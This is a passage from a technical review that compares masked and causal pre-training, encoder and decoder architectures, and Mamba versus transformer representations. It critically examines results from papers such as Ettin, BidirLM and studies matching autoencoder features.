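| Question answering | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

MLM leads clearly on sentence classification and question answering. On token classification, which here means marking the names of people, places and organisations, CLM matches MLM or does slightly better. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name depends less on context from both sides, but leave this for others to test.

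The averages don't show how much the gap between MLM and CLM varies by dataset. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the billion-parameter models score almost the same, with 92.9 for MLM and 92.5 for CLM. On MNLI they are 12.5 points apart. Causal pre-training seems to hurt performance much more on a task that requires comparing two sentences than on one that requires judging a single sentence.

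At 610 million parameters, one dataset, ReCoRD, accounts for 13 of the 20.7 points between the masked and causal models' question-answering averages. ReCoRD asks the model to pick the name that completes a statement about a passage, and the masked model scored 39.9 while the causal one scored 0.4. On SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, the gap was 8.3 points. The causal model's near-zero score suggests that it failed to learn ReCoRD during fine-tuning, whatever its vectors contained beforehand.

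At 610 million parameters, CLM's lead on token classification depends on the masking rate. The causal model scored 92.7, half a point above the masked model trained with 40 per cent masking, but the masked model reached 92.8 with 20 per cent masking. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found no rate that was best for every task and size, so "MLM" covers a family of objectives here, and the choice of masking rate can change which model wins a close comparison.

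Random variation between pre-training runs adds to this uncertainty. At a billion parameters, models scored 68.4 on question answering with 20 per cent of tokens hidden, 62.0 with 30 per cent and 70.3 with 40 per cent. There is no obvious reason why the middle rate should do so much worse than the other two. Each model came from a single pre-training run, so the dip might not appear in another run.

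The model trained with causal language modeling (CLM) learned faster at first, likely in part because CLM computes its loss on every token. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter causal model led the masked model by 6.1 points on sentence classification and 10.7 on retrieval. By 20,000 steps, the masked model had overtaken it on both. The causal model was also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning, which makes it easier to use but is not direct evidence of what its vectors encode.

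### A new mask at fine-tuning

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with a bidirectional mask, including those pre-trained with a causal one. The causal models therefore had to learn the labelled task while adjusting to context from the right, which their attention weights had not been trained to use. They had at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each to do both.

This may explain part of the gap on MNLI, where the billion-parameter causal model scored 71.9, below the 210-million-parameter causal model's 74.6. The larger model may have adapted less well to the new mask in so few steps, since it's unlikely to have learned less about English from the same texts.

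Ettin's results fit this explanation. Weller and colleagues mention no change of mask for fine-tuning, and they tried up to four passes over MNLI's training data. Their decoders trailed their encoders by 3.1 points at 400 million parameters and by 1.9 at a billion. For Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the gap was 7.1 points at 610 million and 12.5 at a billion. Encoders did better on MNLI in both projects, but their advantage shrank with size in Ettin and grew in the other. The projects also used different amounts and kinds of text, so the mask is only one possible reason their results differ.

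In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the one behind the 38 models, tested the change of mask separately. They switched two finished causal models, Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B, to bidirectional attention only for fine-tuning. Scores rose on token classification and retrieval but fell on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and on Seahorse, where the model rates summaries.

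Training the models to predict hidden words with the new mask before fine-tuning, using 10 billion tokens, improved scores on every task. Gemma gained 9.0 points on Seahorse and 0.8 on XNLI, while Qwen gained 8.4 and 2.7. A causal model that changes its mask only at fine-tuning can therefore do worse than its pre-training would allow. The extra training also gave the models more text and a new objective, so the improvement is not due to practice with the mask alone.

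### Why two teams disagree about switching objectives

If MLM produces better encoders but CLM learns faster, combining them might help. Weller and colleagues trained their finished decoders further on a masked objective and concluded that this could not replace training with MLM from the start. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that CLM followed by MLM gave better encoders than MLM alone. The experiments differed in budget, starting point and baseline, which may explain why their conclusions seem opposed.

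| | Weller and colleagues | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, from scratch | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM first | 2 trillion tokens | 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the budget | 100 billion tokens |
| State at the switch | finished decoder | learning rate still high | finished decoder |
| Masked training added | 50 billion tokens | rest of the budget | 5, 28 or 52 billion tokens |
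| Tokens hidden | 15 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Share of masked training | 2 per cent | 25 to 75 per cent | 5 to 34 per cent |
| Baseline | MLM for 2 trillion tokens | MLM for the same budget | MLM for the same total |

(For the largest Ettin models, the first two amounts were about a third as large.)

After the switch and 50 billion additional training tokens, Ettin's 400-million-parameter decoder scored 87.6 on MNLI, slightly below its original 88.2 and well below the 91.3 that the encoder reached without the extra tokens. Its retrieval score rose from 39.9 to 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the encoder. At a billion parameters, the converted decoder scored 43.2 on retrieval and the encoder 43.4. The claim that continued training does not close the gap therefore fits the MNLI results, but on retrieval most of the gap closed.

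Weller and colleagues also made the opposite switch, taking encoders trained with MLM and training them with CLM for 50 billion tokens. The three smallest converted encoders did about as well on the generative tasks as decoders of their size. The largest averaged 52.2, compared with 59.0 for the decoder. On MNLI, the converted encoders stayed ahead of the original decoders at every size, so the MLM training still had an effect. They kept less of their ability to identify whom a pronoun refers to, with the 400-million-parameter encoder's accuracy falling from 70.3 to 54.0 per cent.

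In the experiment from scratch, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split a fixed number of training steps between the two objectives. These are the results for models with 610 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Share of steps on CLM | Sentence classification | Token classification | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
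| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Spending a quarter of the steps on CLM gave the best result on all four tasks. But the gain on retrieval is smaller than the margin of error, and most of the gain on question answering again comes from ReCoRD. The pure MLM baseline also hid 40 per cent of tokens, and hiding 20 per cent worked better on three of the tasks. At that rate, pure MLM scored 87.6 and 92.8 on the two kinds of classification and 65.0 on question answering, closing about two thirds of the gap to the mixed schedule on both kinds of classification and nearly half of it on question answering. The lower rate made retrieval worse.

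The continued-training comparison started with a causal model and a masked model, each already trained on 100 billion tokens. After both trained on 52 billion more tokens with MLM, the model that had started with CLM led by 0.9 points on sentence classification and 0.6 on token classification. It trailed by 1.0 on question answering, and the two were nearly equal on retrieval.

The shortest continuation, about 5 billion tokens, comes closest to Ettin's proportions. The converted model scored 85.4 on sentence classification and 47.9 on question answering, against 87.1 and 63.6 for the model trained by MLM throughout. In both projects, a short masked phase after long causal training was not enough to match a model trained only by MLM. Weller and colleagues did not try a short causal phase followed by a long masked one, the schedule that worked best for the other team.

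Weller and colleagues think the advantage of starting with CLM is probably an artefact of the small budget, because CLM gets more out of limited text and MLM needs longer to catch up. If they are right, the advantage should shrink as the budget grows. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested budgets of about 28, 52 and 100 billion tokens. As the budget grew, the lead of the schedule with 25 per cent CLM fell from 5.0 points to roughly zero on retrieval, but rose from 2.3 to 5.0 points on question answering. On sentence classification, it fell from 0.6 to 0.2 points and then rose to 0.9. All three budgets are far below Ettin's 2 trillion tokens, so the explanation may still hold at that scale, but so far only retrieval shows the predicted trend.

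### A causal detour for finished encoders

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) instead started with encoders that had already completed long MLM training. They adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, to medical text. If CLM only helps undertrained models, it should do little for these two.

One copy of each encoder was trained on medical text using CLM with a causal mask, then switched back to MLM with bidirectional attention for a tenth as many tokens. The baseline used MLM in both phases, with the same data, schedule and number of tokens. The scores below are averages after fine-tuning on eight French or eleven English tasks.

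| Model | Tokens in first phase | MLM throughout | CLM detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150M | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350M | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150M | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150M | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350M | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The detour did better on all eight French tasks at the smaller size, though the gains on the two tasks of marking medical terms were only 0.1 and 0.5 points. The English gains are small enough that a second pre-training run might change them. Touchent and de la Clergerie repeated only the fine-tuning for these scores, with five or nine seeds.

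The French result counts against a simple version of Weller and colleagues' explanation, because these encoders were past the early stage of training, though they were still at an early stage with medical text. The gain from CLM was larger in French, where ModernCamemBERT had been trained on general web pages, than in English, where ModernBERT had probably already been trained on scientific literature. For the smaller English model, the gain fell from 0.5 to 0.3 points when the training budget rose from 10 to 50 billion tokens, although the mixture of texts also changed. CLM may help most when a model is new to the kind of text, however long it has been trained on other kinds.

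### Where the detour changed the vectors

Touchent and de la Clergerie also compared the models' vectors layer by layer, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they averaged the token vectors of each of 500 texts and put the averages in a matrix, X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per text. After centring the columns, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar each pair of texts is in each model. The measure is

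CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) · tr(L²)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. It is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. The results are given as divergence, 1 − CKA.

The smaller French detour model and its MLM baseline had an overall divergence of 56.5 per cent. Two MLM models that differed only in their seed had a divergence of 49.7 per cent, so most of the 56.5 per cent could have arisen without any change of objective.

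In layers 0 to 7, the detour and baseline models diverged 5 to 44 times as much as the two seeds did. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio was close to 1. The difference hardly changed over 8 billion further tokens of MLM, which made the masked phase about as long as the causal one.

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested whether the early layers mattered for the scores by freezing some layers' weights during the causal phase. With layers 0 to 7 frozen, the French average fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the baseline's 58.9. With layers 8 to 14 frozen, it was 61.2. Freezing layers 0 to 7 only during the return to MLM also gave 61.2, so the useful change in the early layers had already happened during the causal phase.

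They conclude that changes in the early layers are necessary for the benefit. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between layers and scores, but it lacks a control that freezes the same layers in the model trained with MLM throughout. If that baseline had also lost two points, the experiment would show that adapting to medical text requires changes in the early layers under any objective.

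Copying the early layers of the detour model into the baseline did not transfer the benefit. On DiaMED, a task of classifying clinical cases, a linear probe scored 39.9 on the detour model's frozen vectors and 32.8 on the baseline's. The baseline scored 31.9 with the copied early layers and 35.3 with the copied middle layers, the best result of any transplant. The later layers of each model had presumably adapted to their own early layers, so the detour model's early layers were of little use in another network, even though they were necessary during training.

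Touchent and de la Clergerie tried the reverse detour on a decoder, Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters. They removed the causal mask, trained the model with MLM, and then returned it to CLM. The result diverged by 26.3 per cent from a model trained without the detour, compared with 67.2 per cent for the larger French encoder. They suggest that returning to CLM erases more of the detour's effect because every token contributes to the loss, whereas only 15 per cent of tokens do in the return to MLM.

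The comparison supports that idea only weakly, and they call it exploratory. The models differ in family, language and original training data. The French encoder's detour was also two and a half times as long as Gemma's. The smaller encoder's detour matched Gemma's at 10 billion tokens, and its divergence was 56.5 per cent. They give no seed-only divergence for Gemma, so it isn't clear how much of its 26.3 per cent divergence comes from the detour. They note that a proper test needs an encoder and a decoder from the same family, which Ettin's pairs provide.

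### What probes find in the frozen vectors

The 7-point gap on DiaMED is one of the few results here that directly concern frozen vectors. In a second probing experiment, Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted a medical fact into a long document and trained a small nonlinear probe to detect it from the special sentence token's vector. The probe was right 62.2 per cent of the time for the detour model and 51.6 per cent for the baseline.

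They interpret this as better use of long contexts, with the largest advantage for facts in the middle of the document. But the baseline was close to chance overall, and its 43 per cent on the longest documents is below chance. Each length had only about 45 test items, so the pattern across lengths is uncertain. As in the experiment by Alajrami and Aletras, the probe received only the sentence token's vector, so the baseline may have encoded the fact in other tokens' vectors.

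In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) compared the two schedules on a wider range of probes. They trained two Turkish encoders, each with 149 million parameters, for 10,000 steps. One used MLM throughout, and the other used CLM for the first quarter and MLM for the rest. The two scored almost the same on linear probes of their frozen vectors.

| Test on frozen vectors | MLM only | CLM, then MLM |
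|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| News category | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Relation between two sentences | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Positive or negative review | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Right passage ranked first | 3.0 | 10.9 |

The last row shows retrieval without a probe. Yılmaz and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each query and passage, then ranked the passages by cosine similarity. The model that had started with CLM ranked the right passage first more than three times as often.

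They attribute the contrast to the geometry of the vectors. In the model trained only with MLM, a single direction accounted for 28.1 per cent of the variance, against 11.9 per cent in the other. A strong shared direction makes all texts appear similar under cosine similarity, much as one very large number did in LLaDA. A linear probe can give that direction little weight and use the rest. Both models may therefore contain about the same information about part of speech and topic, but differ in how easily a fixed similarity measure can use it.

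This geometry may be a feature of short training. The final MoganBert-TR trained on 237 billion tokens, starting with 36 billion of CLM, and its largest direction accounted for 8.2 per cent of the variance. In three other Turkish encoders, all trained by MLM without a causal phase, the figure was between 6.3 and 9.2 per cent. Random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.98 in MoganBert-TR, higher than in any of the three. The four models differ in data and some differ in architecture, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a second full-length run by MLM alone would be. But it suggests that a model trained only by MLM can lose its dominant direction with enough training, which would fit Weller and colleagues' view that a causal start mainly helps while training is short.

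## Experiments that change the architecture

The paired encoders and decoders have the same kinds of layers but differ in their masks and objectives. Other experiments change more of the network, either by adding a second stack of layers to make an encoder-decoder or by replacing attention with a recurrent state. These changes make it harder to keep everything else equal, because networks with different parts can rarely match in depth, memory and distribution of parameters at once.

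### Five models on the same multilingual text

In 2024, Li and colleagues trained two encoder-decoders and three models with a single stack of layers, then probed and fine-tuned all five. The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment is still useful because it varies both architecture and objective. The training data was about 196 million sentences from United Nations documents and film subtitles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Translation needs sentence pairs and CLM needs whole documents, so the researchers kept only text that could serve as both. Every model used 512-dimensional vectors, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 600,000 training steps.

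The table gives accuracy in English. "Names" is the task of marking which tokens belong to a name, and "sentence pairs" is XNLI, the multilingual version of MNLI.

| Model | Part of speech, probe | Part of speech, fine-tuned | Names, probe | Names, fine-tuned | Sentence pairs, probe | Sentence pairs, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, translation | 92.2 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
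| Encoder-decoder, denoising | 78.9 | 92.4 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 48.6 | 57.8 |
| Single stack, CLM | 69.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 89.9 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| Single stack, CLM with translation | 63.0 | 91.7 | 79.1 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 49.8 |
| Single stack, MLM | 37.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 93.3 | 45.6 | 59.4 |

Pre-training the encoder-decoder on translation gave better results than pre-training it on denoising on all four tasks, including sentiment, in all six languages, both with probes and after fine-tuning. These 48 comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same two pre-trained models. Still, this is the least confounded result in the study, because the two models shared their architecture, text and readout.

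In the single stack, adding translation to CLM lowered the score on the English part-of-speech probe. Statisticians call this kind of pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Its size is the difference between two differences:

(translation − no translation, encoder-decoder) − (translation − no translation, single stack).

For English parts of speech, the translation objective adds about 13 points in the encoder-decoder and subtracts about 6 in the single stack. The difference between these effects, or the interaction, is about 19 points, and because the effects have opposite signs, the best objective depends on the architecture.

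Li and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from translation only if it processes the source and the target separately. That is plausible, because the vectors in a single causal stack also have to predict the next source word, which a translation model's encoder never does. But the experiment can't measure the interaction cleanly, because the baseline without translation is denoising in one architecture and CLM in the other. The probed encoder also had bidirectional attention, while the single stack that learned to translate had a causal mask, so the mask may explain part of the 19 points.

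The number of layers is another problem, because Li and colleagues list twelve for every model without saying whether an encoder-decoder has twelve in total or twelve in each stack. If it has twelve in each, it is much larger than the other models. If it has twelve in total, the probe uses representations from its encoder after six layers but from the single-stack models after twelve.

### Why the ranking reverses after fine-tuning

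Among the single-stack models, the causal model scored 31 points higher than the masked model on the English part-of-speech probe, but 4 points lower after fine-tuning. The same reversal occurred in all six languages. This can happen because fine-tuning can change how the layers combine words, and a model with bidirectional attention can then use the words on both sides to choose a label.

However, the masked model's 37.9 per cent is so low that the probe itself may have failed. Giving every English word its most common part of speech usually labels most words correctly, and the word should be identifiable from a masked model's last vector, since Voita and colleagues found that masked models recover word identity in their later layers. By comparison, the Turkish encoder that Yılmaz and colleagues trained only with MLM reached 87.6 per cent on a linear part-of-speech probe.

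The learning rate is a likely cause. Li and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.0001 for every probe and every fine-tuning run, and trained for ten passes over the data. With their optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the length of the model's vectors. If one model's vectors are half as long as another's, its probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions and takes about twice as many steps to reach them. The same number of passes can therefore be enough to fully train one probe but leave another barely trained.

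Other results suggest that some of the classifiers learned little or nothing. The probe on the masked model scored 84.29 per cent on Arabic names, with no variation across five seeds. So did the fine-tuned model that combined CLM with translation. This would happen if both classifiers labelled every token as not part of a name. Li and colleagues count Arabic names as an exception to the causal model's lead in probing, because the causal model scored 84.17, but a 0.12-point difference means nothing when the masked model's probe may have found no names.

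Fine-tuning was not reliable either. On Chinese sentence pairs, the translation model scored 59.0 with a probe and 53.7 after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning could have matched the probe by leaving the model's weights unchanged. On Spanish sentiment, the causal model averaged 47.8 after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 15.6. Those figures would result from four runs at about 55 per cent and one at 20 per cent, which is chance for five classes.

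The masked model did better than the causal one when probed on sentence pairs, by 1.5 to 3.3 points in five of the six languages, so even the probes don't support a general ranking of the two objectives. Li and colleagues also pre-trained each model only once and probed only the last layer, or the encoder's output, which can favour one objective over another. Their results show that the ranking can depend on the test, but the 31-point gap is poor evidence of how much less a masked model encodes.

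### Encoder-decoders up to 8 billion parameters

In a more recent and far larger comparison, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both architectures at five sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens. They then trained every model further on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions.

The objective changed with the architecture. The decoder-only models used CLM on sequences of 2,048 tokens. For the encoder-decoders, Zhang and colleagues cut each sequence in half, gave the first 1,024 tokens to the encoder and had the decoder predict the rest. This objective is called prefix language modelling, and its loss covers only the second half:

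L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1,025 to 2,048.

The encoder-decoders therefore learned to predict only 0.8 trillion tokens, half as many as the decoder-only models did. At the largest size, they had 14 layers each in the encoder and decoder, compared with 32 in the decoder-only model. They also needed an extra normalisation step to keep training stable.

After pre-training, the decoder-only models predicted text better than encoder-decoders with the same number of parameters, but took about twice as much computation to train. With equal computation, the gap almost disappeared. The decoder-only models were clearly better at tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. This was true even when the two types predicted text equally well, as with an 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder and a 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model.

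After instruction training, the encoder-decoders matched the decoder-only models and sometimes beat them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the earlier gap arose mostly because CLM closely resembles the tests, in which a model also has to continue a text. As with Li and colleagues' models, the ranking before the weights adapted to the task poorly predicted the ranking afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the decoder-only models bidirectional attention over the prompt during instruction training. The models' scores rose substantially, and they clearly outscored the encoder-decoders when prompts contained no worked examples. Much of the encoder-decoders' gain from instruction training may therefore come from bidirectional attention rather than from having two stacks.

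The study has no probes, so it provides no direct evidence about representations. Its closest evidence is a set of attention maps, averaged over heads, layers and a few texts. These maps show which positions a layer combines, but not which properties the resulting vectors encode. In both architectures, a decoder position attends mostly to itself and its neighbours. This preference weakens later in a long text, more so in the decoder-only models. When the decoder attends to the encoder's output, it repeatedly attends to the same few input tokens.

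### Finding matching features in Mamba and a transformer

Replacing attention with a recurrent state makes it difficult to compare vectors directly. Mamba's layers have no counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, and the 300th number in a Mamba vector has no particular relation to the 300th in a transformer's. Researchers therefore first convert both sets of vectors into units they can compare.

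They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a few directions at a time. The directions are called features, and no one has to label them in advance. For a vector x, the activation of feature i and the rebuilt vector are

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where training sets wᵢ, bᵢ and the direction dᵢ. The loss penalizes both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activation, so on any one token most features are zero. One feature might be active only on opening brackets, another on website addresses.

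Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method to compare Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a causal transformer. The two models have the same tokenizer, training text (the Pile) and vector size (768 numbers). The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after each layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation with its own. A correlation of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together across the tokens.

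| Pythia's features compared with | Average of the best correlations |
|---|---|
| the same Pythia model, new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The first two rows are needed to interpret the third. Retraining only the autoencoders already lowers the average from 1 to 0.81, and a new pre-training seed lowers it to 0.76. Changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons without autoencoders, they found almost no similarity. Features also tended to match at the same relative depth. A feature from layer 4 of Pythia most often matched one near layer 8 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. The results for RWKV, another recurrent model, were similar but slightly lower.

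The average drop of 0.02 probably understates the effect of the architecture. Mamba's 24 autoencoders offer twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12, which tends to raise the correlation of the best match. The difference also varied between features. For 90 per cent of them, the correlation with Mamba was between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than with the other Pythia model.

A more serious limitation is that the best matches were mostly trivial. Features with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as one punctuation mark or word ending. Any network that passes its input along will contain such features, whatever its architecture. Features for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and below about 0.2 the features rarely had a recognisable meaning. A comparison between two untrained networks would have shown how much of the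 0.74 comes from the shared input, but neither of the study's controls does this.

Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba repeats a pattern it has just encountered. If a text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again later, both Mamba and transformers tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, and another uses that information to find the token that followed A. The researchers replaced internal values in Mamba one at a time and found that the ability depended mainly on the recurrent state in layer 17. There, a short convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens) combines A with B, and the model stores the pair in its state one position after B. Replacing the input to the state at B had almost no effect. Mamba's method is much like the transformer's, but a researcher who examined only the position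 of B would have missed it.

### A 99.98 per cent match

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found that 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features (99.98 per cent) had a match in Pythia. They conclude that architecture may have a negligible effect on a model's core semantic understanding.

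They did not use correlation. They treated a feature as active on a token if its activation was above zero, however slightly, and measured the overlap as

J = (tokens where both features are active) / (tokens where at least one is active).

This is the Jaccard similarity, J, which is 1 when two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues counted two features as aligned if J was above 0.35. They chose this threshold after seeing the results, which ranged from 0.234 to 0.412.

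At a J of 0.35, two features that are active equally often coincide on only 52 per cent of the tokens where each is active. Even the best pair in the study, at 0.412, would coincide on only 58 per cent. This gives little support to the paper's description of the two models as "virtually identical".

Nagaraj and colleagues also don't estimate how much overlap would arise by chance. If a Pythia feature were slightly active on every token, its overlap with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. A Mamba feature active on 36 per cent of tokens would then count as aligned, whatever it responds to. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the features were active. The narrow range of their results suggests a problem of this kind, because features with very different meanings should vary much more in how well they match, as they did for Wang and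 colleagues. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds describe only their own data, and they leave a random baseline to future work.

Their account of the few exceptions is just as uncertain. One Mamba feature was active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. They hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated patterns. But, as they note, Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, and a smaller set of features may have to combine patterns in any model. The 2024 study is still better evidence because its models were closer in size, its autoencoders had equal numbers of features, and it included a seed comparison.

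### How token vectors change with depth

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, give a rather different picture of how similar the architectures are than feature matching does. In the first version of the paper, they measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different tokens at each layer. In the transformers GPT-Neo and Pythia, it stayed at roughly 90 and 70 per cent through most layers, then dropped to about 30 near the end as the tokens became more distinct. In Mamba, it stayed near 10 per cent for most of the depth and rose to 70 by the last layer as the tokens became more alike.

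The 2026 revision covers 21 models and uses effective rank, which is close to 1 if all the token vectors lie along one direction and higher if they spread over many. Effective rank peaked higher in state-space models than in transformers, but state-space models kept far less of it at the output. When Hoang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the order at the output reversed. The loss of effective rank in state-space models therefore depends on how training changes the weights, not on the architecture alone.

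They also used linear probes to test whether a model's last vector reveals where an answer is in a long text. In one task, the text is a list of random keys and values followed by a question about one key, and the probe predicts the position of the matching pair. In the other, the probe predicts which of several documents contains the answer. The table gives average accuracies. "Recurrent" covers Mamba and similar models, and "hybrid" models combine recurrent layers with attention.

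| Models | Keys, best layer | Keys, last layer | Keys, answer in the middle | Documents, best layer | Documents, last layer | Documents, answer in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2 | 78.3 | 88.2 | 68.2 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
| Recurrent | 65.0 | 49.5 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| Hybrid | 99.0 | 92.9 | 98.2 | 60.1 | 40.4 | 43.2 |

When the answer was in the middle document, the recurrent models scored 15.2 per cent, close to the roughly 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven positions. All three groups averaged over 87 per cent on both tasks when the answer was at the end of the text.

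Mamba2's equations suggest a reason. For fixed values of the quantities that the model computes from the text, the weight with which position t draws on an earlier position j is

T(t, j) = Δⱼ ⟨cₜ, bⱼ⟩ aⱼ₊₁ aⱼ₊₂ … aₜ,

where Δⱼ and bⱼ control how token j enters the state, cₜ controls what position t reads from it, and every a is below 1. Each further token multiplies the weight by another such factor, so older information fades. Attention has no built-in fading and computes a separate weight for every earlier token. Fading can't be the whole explanation, however, because the gap between the architectures was largest in the middle of the text and not at the beginning. Hoang and colleagues also point out that everything passing from the earlier to the later part of a text must go through a state of limited size.

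The closest controlled pair is Mamba2-2.7B and a version of it with some attention layers, both trained on the Pile. The version with attention reached 90.8 per cent on the last-layer probe for keys, while Mamba2 reached 55.1 per cent. The two kept similar shares of their token diversity, 11.7 and 10.0 per cent. The position of an answer can therefore still be easy to read from a model that has lost most of its token diversity, so measuring diversity is a poor substitute for probing.

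Architecture does not explain all of the differences. On the keys task, GPT-Neo-2.7B's best layer reached 82.1 per cent and Pythia-2.8B's reached 99.8, although both are causal transformers trained on the Pile. Mamba2-2.7B reached 79.8, much closer to GPT-Neo than Pythia was. On the documents task, however, even the weakest transformer, at 62.9 per cent, outscored the strongest recurrent model, at 47.1. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training histories differ, and say that isolating the effect of architecture would require training new models on the same data at the same scale.

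### Whether the two pictures conflict

The findings are compatible, because two models can share most of their features and still arrange or combine them differently. Wang and colleagues tested whether each Pythia feature has a counterpart anywhere in Mamba that is active on the same tokens. That test does not measure how many directions the tokens of one text occupy at a given layer, or whether the last token's vector contains information from 2,000 tokens earlier.

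The test texts also differ. Wang and colleagues used ordinary web pages, in which a feature that records the position of a requested key would almost never be active. Even if Mamba lacked such a feature, the average similarity over hundreds of thousands of features would barely change. That average mostly reflects features that depend on one token or a short phrase, which a recurrent state handles well. The architectures seem to differ most in how they retrieve specific information from earlier in a text, which a general similarity score hardly measures.

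However, both comparisons use released models. Measuring how much the architecture contributes requires training both kinds of model under the same conditions.

### Sixty-four models under matched conditions

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this on a large scale, with 64 models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. One type was a Llama-style transformer. The other three were recurrent: Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). GLA and GDN both store information in a matrix S, to which each token contributes a key k and a value v:

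GLA: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

GDN: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

GLA lets the old contents fade and adds the new pair. GDN first reads what the matrix already returns for the key, then writes only the correction. Testing whether this correction helps requires comparing the two with everything else equal, but their published versions differ in many other ways. In the table, d is the length of a token's vector.

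| Published version | Numbers in the recurrent state, per block | Parameters in the recurrent layer | Parameters in the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 256d | 4d² | 8d² |
| GDN | 384d | 6d² | 6d² |
| Mamba2 | 512d | two recurrent layers | none |

Allen-Zhu gave all three a state of 256d numbers and the same division of parameters, 6d² for the recurrent layer and 6d² for the MLP (7d² at the largest size). They also had the same depth, vector length, number of heads, tokenizer and seed, and trained on identical batches in the same order. But the matched Mamba2 adds an MLP to the published design and has half as many recurrent layers, so the results apply to a model that nobody else uses.

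The transformers and the recurrent models are less closely matched. They trained on the same number of tokens, but the recurrent models took two to three times as many steps with smaller batches. At 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, the recurrent models also trained on longer sequences, of 16,384 and 12,288 tokens instead of 4,096, and were tried with three learning rates instead of two. Allen-Zhu notes that these differences favour the recurrent models.

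The study's main addition is a small component called a Canon layer, which adds to each vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. It increases the number of parameters by less than 0.2 per cent. The table gives average scores across 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense for models trained on 1 trillion tokens.

| Architecture | 1.3B | 1.3B with Canon | 8B | 8B with Canon |
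|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
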